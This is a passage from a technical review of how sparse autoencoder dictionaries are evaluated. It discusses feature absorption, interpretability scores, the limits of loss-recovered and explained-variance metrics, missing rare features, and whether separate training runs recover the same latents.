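This second latent supplies the missing information about the letter. Its decoder direction aligns only about a fifth as well with the classifier's S direction as the main latent's does, but the latent fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Zeroing it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So although this latent fires only for the word "short", it adds two things to the activation, one of which is the S direction.

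The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate latents would each fire at 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along their sum would fire at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the activation exactly. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use the combined latent every time that word appears and keep the general one for other S-words.

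Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed one feature so that it occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* shows that absorption can occur even if the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one, depending on the strength of the penalty. Forcing each latent to read and write the same direction removed absorption in that work, but it tested this only in toy models.

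Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real SAEs by collecting tokens that the ordinary classifier got right but on which none of the main latents for the letter fired. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent affected the model's spelling much more than the rest did and pointed at least slightly in the classifier's direction. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their figures are too low, because the measure ignores cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents absorb the feature together. The version in *SAEBench* counts both kinds of case.

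No L0 setting produced clean letter latents. Low-L0 SAEs tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while high-L0 SAEs tended to have latents with low precision and high recall. None of the SAEs matched the ordinary classifier.

Auto-interpretability scores almost entirely miss absorption. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of texts and its latent doesn't fire on a fifth of those. Then about 0.2% of the texts where the latent doesn't fire contain the concept. A test with 50 such non-firing texts would include 0.1 that contain the concept on average, so a perfect judge would score 99.9 out of 100. The absorbing latent also scores well, because the explanation "the word 'short'" accurately predicts when it fires. Explained variance doesn't reveal the problem either, since the reconstruction is just as good. Probing with one latent does register the missed cases, because it selects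 texts by concept, but they appear only as lower accuracy, which could have other causes.

Auto-interpretability scores can improve while absorption gets worse. When Karvonen and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, both generally happened for every design, although absorption got only slightly worse for Matryoshka SAEs. A researcher who chose a dictionary by its interpretability score would therefore tend to choose one with more absorption.

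### Scoring without descriptions

Some proposed replacements test directly whether the texts that make a latent fire have something in common. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show an evaluator five short texts. Four make the latent fire, and the fifth is an intruder that makes only other latents fire. The evaluator has to find the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

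Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents and were right 64% of the time, or 78% when the four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations. They were right more than 80% of the time on a third of the latents and less than 30% of the time on one in seven. Because the task uses no description of the latent, a bad description can't lower the score of a latent that has one clear meaning.

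The latent with two meanings also does worse on this test. Four of its firings, chosen at random, share one meaning 41% of the time. In another 44% of cases, three share a meaning and the fourth looks as out of place as the intruder, so an ideal evaluator has to guess between the two. In the remaining 15%, the firings split two and two, and the intruder still stands out. The ideal evaluator would therefore score about 78%, compared with 100% for a clean latent. But real evaluators are far from ideal, and 78% would be among the better scores in the study.

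The four texts in each question come from the same tenth of the latent's range, so a latent that fires strongly for one concept and weakly for another could look consistent at every level. Paulo and Belrose have a second test, in which all five texts make the latent fire but one comes from a different part of the range. If latents only signalled that one concept was present, strong and weak firings would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time when four texts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, but only 13% of the time when four came from the weakest and one from the strongest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents are not both monosemantic and purely on or off. Some latents may represent something that varies by degree, but that doesn't fully explain why the two arrangements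 gave such different results.

Language models can stand in for people on the intruder task. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with human scores at 0.83. The correlation for fuzzing was nearly as high, at 0.77, so it may be a good enough substitute for ranking latents. The correlation for detection, the method closest to what *SAEBench* uses, was only 0.48.

In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) score latents in SAEs for image models without using an evaluator. They describe each image by the set of latents that fire on it above their average level. For any two images that make a given latent fire, they divide the number of latents in both sets by the number in at least one. If one image has latents for wings, beaks and feathers and another has latents for wings, beaks and water, they share two out of four, which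 gives 0.5. A latent's score is the average over many such pairs.

An earlier score used a separate image model to compare the images, but some image models place all pictures close together, which inflates the score. The new and earlier scores ranked some latents differently. For example, one latent fired on a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food, and another on islands and musical instruments. The new score was 0.05 for the first and 0.12 for the second, while the earlier score was higher for the first.

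Filus and Pokuciński also deleted the latent most relevant to a class of image and measured how much a classifier's accuracy on that class fell. Accuracy tended to fall more for SAEs with higher average coherence, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.84 depending on the image model. The older score had a higher correlation for two of the three image models, so the new one is not clearly better.

Coherence also differs from having a single meaning. A latent for the colour red would get a low score because it would fire on tomatoes and fire engines, which have little in common besides their colour. Beaks and feathers usually appear together, so a latent that fired on both would score high despite mixing two meanings.

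### Annotated concepts and paraphrases

Other measures check whether a latent misses cases it should respond to. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared latents of image SAEs with human labels, such as the pattern on a bird's breast. For each label, they searched for up to three latents that together fired on the images with that label, and measured the match by F1. The score falls if the latents miss labelled images or fire on others, so it can reflect absorption as well as second meanings that occur in the dataset. Allowing several latents also avoids penalising feature splitting.

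A latent can still match a labelled attribute by responding to something that merely accompanies it. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a plain breast and with a spotted one. In the spotted version, latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. Like the sentence about a female doctor given to Lee and colleagues' translation model, these pairs separate two things that usually go together.

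The two measures sometimes diverged. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match with human labels, corrected for what an untrained SAE of the same size achieves, kept improving up to a dictionary of 2,048 latents, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On pictures of everyday scenes, a better match didn't predict a better response. Larger dictionaries evidently contain more latents that fit the labels for the wrong reasons. Like the labelled tests in *SAEBench*, the method can't assess concepts that nobody has annotated.

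A similar check for text is to reword a passage and see whether the same latents fire. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it still fires after a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different values of k, the number of latents each SAE may use at once. For rare latents (defined as those firing 0.5–5% of the time), average sensitivity fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128, while reconstruction improved. Common latents remained much more stable.

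They trace the drop to the TopK cutoff. One rare latent ranked 128th, just inside the cutoff, and fell to 155th after a paraphrase, so it stopped activating even though the meaning hadn't changed. With a larger k, more latents have values close to the cutoff, and small changes reorder them. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps a latent ranked above its competitors when the wording changes. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 46.7% to 55.5% in GPT-2 but made no real difference in Gemma-2-9B.

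Sensitivity measures a kind of unreliability that standard scores don't. But a latent for a particular word should not fire on a paraphrase that drops the word, so low sensitivity is not always a fault. A latent with two meanings can also be perfectly sensitive if it fires on paraphrases of both. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at high L0. Letting more latents fire may reduce absorption but make rare latents less stable, although the two results come from different models.

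### Atomic interpretable units

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that it is not enough for a dictionary's latents to be good individually. They want the latents to form "atomic interpretable units", with one latent for each concept and one concept for each latent.

One of their criticisms concerns the choice of test texts. They imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of texts would probably contain neither, so the description "Socrates" would get a perfect score for predicting that the latent fires on none of them. This is a fair objection to purely random samples, but Paulo and colleagues avoid the problem by including 100 texts on which each latent fires.

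Zhang and Wang's alternative gives the judge three texts, on which the latent fires weakly, moderately and strongly. The judge has to rank them by firing strength using only the description, and guessing succeeds one time in six. This detects descriptions that are right about when a latent fires but wrong about how strongly. For 80 artificial latents, they compared a correct description with one that swapped the moderate and strong cases. The correct description scored higher all 80 times on their test, but at most 22 times on tests based only on whether the latent fires.

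The ranking test can still miss a second meaning. If B activates the latent weakly, a judge given the description "A" will correctly rank the B text last.

Their other criticism is that averaging over latents treats them all as equally important. In the dictionaries they studied, which had thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation. So they grouped latents by their share of the activation. Across more than 600 SAEs, the quarter with the largest share scored 61.8% on the ranking test, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and didn't appear in JumpReLU SAEs, but it means a simple average slightly overstates the score of the latents that people will meet most often.

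Zhang and Wang also describe a fault that no score for a single latent can detect, which they call feature sharding. In a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven in common, so each could have its own accurate description. But their decoder directions are similar, with a cosine of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to activations on which neither latent was firing, both usually raised the model's score for the same next word, so the latents have much the same effect on the model despite their different descriptions.

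## Does accurate reconstruction show that nothing has been left out?

Scores for individual latents can't reveal a feature that the dictionary has missed, because that feature has no latent to test. Researchers who want to show that a dictionary is complete instead evaluate the whole reconstruction, using two common measures. Explained variance compares the reconstructed activations with the originals, and loss recovered compares the predictions the model makes from each.

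### Loss recovered and its baseline

A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. To compute loss recovered, Karvonen and colleagues run the model on the same text three times: normally, with reconstructions in place of the activations at one layer, and with those activations set to zero. Then

loss recovered = (loss with deletion − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with deletion − original loss).

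Suppose the original loss is 3.0, deletion raises it to 12.0, and the reconstructions give 3.3. The score is 8.7 / 9.0, or 96.7%, even though the model now typically gives the right token about 26% less probability than before (e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74). The 0.3 rise in loss may be as large as the gap between this model and a much smaller one.

The score also depends on how much the deletion raises the loss. If deletion had raised the loss only to 4.0, the same reconstructions would have scored 70%.

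This makes published figures hard to compare. Bricken and colleagues' baseline was a one-layer model with its feed-forward layer deleted, which could still make predictions from its attention layer and the current token. Their main dictionary, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. Gao and colleagues instead zeroed the residual stream, the running total through which each layer passes its results to the next. This erases everything the model has computed so far, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 recovered 98.2%.

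Gao and colleagues put little weight on the 98.2% figure and prefer to ask how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The shortfall is therefore 1.8% on the first scale and 90% on the second. The second figure is so much larger partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so the last small improvements take a lot of compute. Neither figure measures the share of features missing from the dictionary.

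### When one direction dominates the variance

Explained variance has a different weakness because it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. In many language models, a few numbers in the activation are enormous at certain tokens, largely regardless of the text. These "massive activations" can put almost all of the variance along a single direction.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, separated that direction from the rest. If it holds a share w of the variance, then

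unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere).

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.9989. The SAEs left 33% of the variance in other directions unexplained, but this adds only 0.0011 × 33%, or about 0.04%, to the total unexplained variance. Explained variance was therefore 99.96%.

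The standard score understates the error outside the dominant direction by a factor of 1/(1 − w). This factor is about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 33 for GPT-2 and less than 5 for Gemma-2-2B. For the public *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries, Delisle and Tan measured a factor of about 2.1. Dropping the first token of each text sometimes solves the problem. It cuts w from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but w stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations without the dominant direction and added it back afterwards. This reduced the error elsewhere by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models they tested, so most of the error was not a side effect of the dominant direction.

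Explained variance and loss can also rank dictionaries differently. *ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable part of each activation and trains the SAE on what remains. In Pythia-1.4B, the resulting dictionaries explained less variance than ordinary ones, but they preserved the model's predictions better when their reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

### An experiment with 3,200 known features

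Neither measure counts features. A count is possible with the artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, because they are built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features are active at once, each with a strength close to 1.

In the first version, every feature is active with the same probability, 0.00625. In the second, the probabilities range from about 1 in 316,000 to about 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, because feature probabilities in real models are thought to have a similarly long tail. Each SAE has the correct size and L0, and the paper compares each true feature with the nearest decoder direction.

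| SAE design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 features out of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Someone who saw only that score could not have told the dictionary that found 43% of the features from those that found less than a tenth. With equal frequencies, the three designs that found almost none of the features still explained about 67%.

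The SAEs in the unequal version found almost exclusively the most frequent features. Missing the rarer ones has little effect on reconstruction because a feature adds variance roughly in proportion to how often it is active. Given the stated range of probabilities, the rarest 1,600 features together supply only about 0.7% of the variance, while the most frequent 8% supply more than half. An SAE could therefore miss half of all the features and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance.

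Rarity can't explain the failures in the equal version, where each feature supplies the same 1/3,200 of the variance. The three failing designs must have rebuilt the activations from wrong directions. This is possible because, with 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 will come fairly close to most points. The same paper reports good reconstruction on real activations even from dictionaries whose directions were kept close to random ones.

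The set-up is somewhat unrealistic because its features activate independently, whereas a real model's features are correlated. The paper argues that correlations would only make the task harder, and reports that TopK also came closest to the true features on *SynthSAEBench*, which has correlated features.

Crowding may matter more. When 20 features with random directions are active in 100 dimensions, a direct reading of any one of them picks up interference of about √(19/100), or 44% of its own strength. With 60 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the figure would be 16%. Nobody knows how many features are active in Gemma-2-2B, but recovery may well be easier there than in the experiment. The paper attributes TopK's advantage to the artificial setting, since TopK did no better than the other designs in the paper's comparisons on real activations. The recovery rates are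 therefore a poor guide to how many features real SAEs miss. The finding about explained variance is more reliable, because one clear case is enough to show that an SAE can get a respectable score while missing nearly all the features.

An SAE can miss common features as well as rare ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a formula for what an SAE recovers and shows that SAEs underestimate the strength of features that share dimensions with others. In one example, three features have true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the third is lost and the first appears strongest.

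### Rare features in language models

Real dictionaries very likely miss rare features too. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes an SAE that had found 13 million features in Claude. They included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guesses that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. This estimate extrapolates from one city and assumes that the model has a separate feature for each place. Olah compares the unseen features to dark matter and thinks it may be effectively impossible to find features below a certain frequency.

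Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain why training leaves rare features until last. They assume that each feature is either on or off. Whenever a feature is on, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, but only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. A latent for a feature with frequency p therefore reduces the average loss by p(1 − λ), so N latents reduce the loss most when they cover the N most frequent features.

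If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), the error remaining with a dictionary of N features falls as N^−α. With α = 0.5, the dictionary must be 100 times larger to cut the remaining error to a tenth. Bricken and colleagues expected a similar pattern, and warned that the fraction of loss explained may be misleading because each further gain would take more and more features.

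Loss recovered is no better at detecting rare features, because it is also an average over tokens. If a missing feature is active on one token in 100,000 and its absence raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by 0.00005. In the earlier example, where deletion raised the loss from 3.0 to 12.0, the score would fall by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

But a rare feature may be the one a researcher most needs, such as one for a particular poison. Measuring the loss only on texts about poisons would show that something is missing, but researchers can do this only for topics they think to check.

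### What the reconstruction error contains

Gao and colleagues found that their results fitted better with an added error term that doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. Larger dictionaries would steadily remove any error caused by missing rare features, so those features don't seem to be the whole problem. In their formula for GPT-4, this floor is about 20% of the variance when 32 latents fire on each token and about 18% when 128 do. The floor can't hold for dictionaries of unlimited size, but it describes the trend over the sizes they trained. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise.

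*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines the reconstruction error of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. "Dark matter" here means all the variance the SAEs leave unexplained, not only the rare features Olah used the term for. The paper fits the best linear predictor of the error, x − x̂, from the activation x and tests it on 97,000 new activations.

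If an SAE ignores certain directions, a linear function of the activation should predict part of its error. For example, if activations have three numbers and the SAE reproduces only the first two, the error is always the third number, which is a linear function of the activation. Linear prediction accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half.

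Engels and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.5 between the predicted error and the activation. The cosine would be near 1 if the only problem were that reconstructions are too short, which they are by about 10% in the Gemma SAEs. Engels and colleagues also found that large SAEs do badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

At a fixed L0, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, as it should if larger SAEs pick up features that smaller ones missed. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models. It seemed to fall somewhat in the other layers tested, but there were too few SAEs there to be sure. Raising L0 reduced the nonlinear part.

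Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part mostly doesn't consist of features not yet learned. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. These differences are small and come from a single original SAE. The length of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the activation. If this part were a sum of separate features at nearly right angles, its length should be easy to predict, because its squared length would be roughly the sum of theirs.

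The model seems to depend on the nonlinear part of the error, whatever it is. Restoring either part of the error to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear part was also hard to remove. A slower encoder that searches for the best latents for each activation cut the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. SAE outputs from earlier components of the model predicted only 4–14% of it.

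*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) later used the same split to diagnose SAEs specialised for one domain, treating a large linear part as a sign that the SAE has missed linear features. It is still unclear what the nonlinear part consists of.

### Features that are not single directions

Some of what a model represents may not be a sum of separate directions. Days of the week, for example, can lie around a circle. Four latents pointing east, north, west and south can reconstruct every point on that circle exactly, with at most two firing at a time, although none of them stands for a day. Seven latents, one for each day, would reconstruct the seven days just as well. Explained variance is 1 in both cases, so it can't show which dictionary has a latent for Wednesday.

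In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such shapes in Llama-3.1-8B for days, years, colours and temperatures, among others. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the model's output smoothly. They say an SAE captures a shape if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it, with no more latents than the dimensions the shape occupies.

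Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs and kept only those with an explained variance above 0.85. In every design, reconstructing a shape well took many more latents than the shape has dimensions, and the latents partly duplicated one another. For the shape representing calendar years, some latents fired only on years with a particular final digit, while others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues stress that an SAE with good reconstruction necessarily preserves the shape somewhere in its latents. But a person reading the latents one at a time would not see the shape.

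Curved features could also cause SAEs to miss more rare features. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen. If extra latents keep lowering the loss on a common curved feature, the SAE may use them there instead of on rarer features. In an extreme simulation, one such feature took up so many of the SAE's 100 million latents that it found only 3 million features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case is closer to real models.

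If some features are curved, it isn't obvious what a complete list of features would contain. Olah describes a curved feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which is privileged. It then makes little sense to ask whether each one has a latent. A more workable standard would require an identifiable group of latents for each curved feature, but neither explained variance nor loss recovered tests for that.

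### What high and low scores establish

A high explained variance limits what can be missing. If it is 0.99, the SAE can't have entirely dropped any direction that carries more than 1% of the variance. Loss recovered gives a similar limit once it is converted back into a rise in loss. If the loss rises by 0.3 on average, a feature whose absence raises it by 5 per token could be missing on at most 6% of tokens, assuming the reconstruction doesn't improve predictions elsewhere. These limits rule out gaps that are both common and large, but many features could still be missing within that 6% of tokens.

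A low score shows that the reconstruction is poor, but the cause may not be a missing feature. The right latents may fire too weakly, or the activations may contain noise. The kind of error matters as well as its size. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors harm a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. According to Engels and colleagues, later studies found that this gap disappeared when the comparison errors pointed from one real activation toward another.

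A low score for loss recovered is more worrying for anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour, because the model no longer behaves like the original when it runs on the reconstructions. Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction at a given sparsity "necessary but not sufficient". That is right for a claim that the dictionary is complete, but an incomplete dictionary can still contain good latents. For example, Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script came from the dictionary that recovered only 79% of the loss.

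## Do separate training runs find the same features?

The recovery claim is that an SAE's latents are the units the model itself uses, rather than one of many equally good ways to divide up its activations. A simple check is to train the SAE twice. If both runs score equally well but learn different latents, the scores can't show that either set is the one the model uses.

### Matching latents across random seeds

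Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

Latents come out of training in an arbitrary order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. They paired the latents once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

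Two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so chance matches are not a concern at the 0.7 threshold. But a match at 0.7 is far from exact, because only about half of one direction's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the other.

Even so, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

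These "orphan" latents had lower detection scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The closest available match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to fire on characters inside longer words. A latent can therefore have a good interpretability score and still not reappear in another training run.

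Orphans could still be real features. If a model has far more features than the dictionary has latents, each run might find a different selection of them. In that case, adding more runs should eventually produce a match for every orphan. The share of orphans fell as Paulo and Belrose added runs, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that keeps falling. Nine runs are too few to rule out that the model has a very large number of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is better seen as a useful decomposition than as a list of the features a model "truly" uses.

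### Architecture, dictionary size and training time

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also compared designs, all with 16,384 latents:

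| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

Among the four SAEs with an L0 near 60, the two that reconstruct best have the least stable latents across training runs, so a researcher who chose by explained variance would pick one of those two.

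The average latent in the main TopK experiment reappeared in about 75% of runs, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. But Paulo and Belrose used a different model, a dictionary twice as large and a stricter matching rule. They also found that agreement between runs falls as dictionaries grow, which counts against the idea that larger SAEs will converge on the true features.

Agreement also falls as k rises. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three values of k. The share of latents that reappeared in all three runs was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, most latents fired rarely or never, but even among the active ones only about 16% reappeared in all three runs.

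Longer training reduces the share of unstable features up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, that share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which latents are stable, meaning that they reappear in other runs. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lay to its neighbours in the dictionary. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

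### Stitching and meta-SAEs

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). Comparing training runs with different seeds tests uniqueness, and the paper introduces tests for the other two properties.

Their test of completeness, called stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If inserting a latent lowers the reconstruction error, that latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably had that information already, and the stitched version now adds it twice.

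Of the 1,536 latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, 657 had no counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in a 768-latent SAE trained on the same model. One of these fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". In a post on the Alignment Forum, Bussmann and Leask report that 628 of the 657 lowered the smaller SAE's reconstruction error when inserted into it one at a time. Inserting all of them cut the error by almost 10%.

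The post puts the share of novel latents at 35%, and Lin and Liu cite "approximately one-third", but for this pair of SAEs the share is 43% (657 of 1,536). The line between novel latents and the rest is also blurry, because 281 of the 879 latents that had a counterpart lowered the error too. Some of those may carry new information, while others may only make up for latents that fire too weakly. Either way, the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Leask and colleagues found novel latents at each further step they examined, up to 12,288 latents, so there is little reason to think any of the larger dictionaries was complete.

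"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents are atomic, meaning that they can't be split into smaller features. It trains a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE splits latents into "meta-latents", just as an ordinary SAE splits activations into latents. A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, applied to a dictionary of 49,152 latents, used about four meta-latents for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents that included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

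The sparsity penalty can produce such compounds. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, so two fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, so only one fires. The larger SAE's activations are sparser, but its latents match the model's six features less closely.

This evidence is weaker than the stitching evidence. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A model might also have a genuine Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with those for Germany and science because the concepts are related. Still, the parts do seem to match the latents they make up. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

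If Leask and colleagues are right, enlarging a dictionary makes it more complete but less atomic, so no size achieves both. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Similar scores from different dictionaries

Benchmark scores can stabilise long before the latents do. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs of the same design trained on 500 million. On *SAEBench*, the SAEs trained on less data often scored close to the 500-million-token ones for loss recovered and for probing with a single latent. Auto-interpretability and absorption scores didn't improve consistently with more data.

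Ghosh and colleagues then used Paulo and Belrose's method to match the latents of each Gemma-2-2B SAE to those of the 500-million-token version. In the table, "same partner" means the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and "shared" means both cosine similarities also reach 0.7.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
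| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens can score much like the reference SAE on several measures even though 71% of its latents have no strict match in the reference. Those scores therefore can't be evidence that either dictionary has the right latents. The smaller budget may not explain all of the mismatch, because two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens from different seeds would probably also have some latents that don't match.

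The "same partner" figures may overstate how similar the dictionaries are. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same initial weights. In one of those two pairs the average cosine is below 0.2, so the latents may be partners only because of this shared initialization.

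### Unstable latents within reproducible subspaces

Training on more data will not necessarily make two dictionaries more similar. Ghosh and colleagues prove that it does if training finds the lowest possible loss and every dictionary with that loss has the same latents. Real training may get stuck before it reaches the minimum, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain their results. Several dictionaries with different latents may also share the lowest loss.

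Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the latter. The unstable latents in different runs point in different directions but lie in much the same subspace (the set of points reachable by combining certain directions, such as a plane in a three-dimensional room). The main directions of one run's unstable latents described other runs' unstable latents almost as well as that run's own. The runs therefore seem to share a region of activation space but divide it differently. The region is large, however, with an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

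Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make latents unstable. They don't claim that crowding explains every unstable latent in a real model.

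Bhalla and colleagues offer a related defence of SAEs. When a concept lies along a curve, as the days of the week do, different runs can cover the curve with different latents and be equally right. For example, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane can reconstruct every point on a circle. Turning all three by 60 degrees gives a second dictionary that reconstructs the circle equally well. Each latent is now 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the first dictionary, a cosine of 0.5, so no pair would pass the usual threshold for a match.

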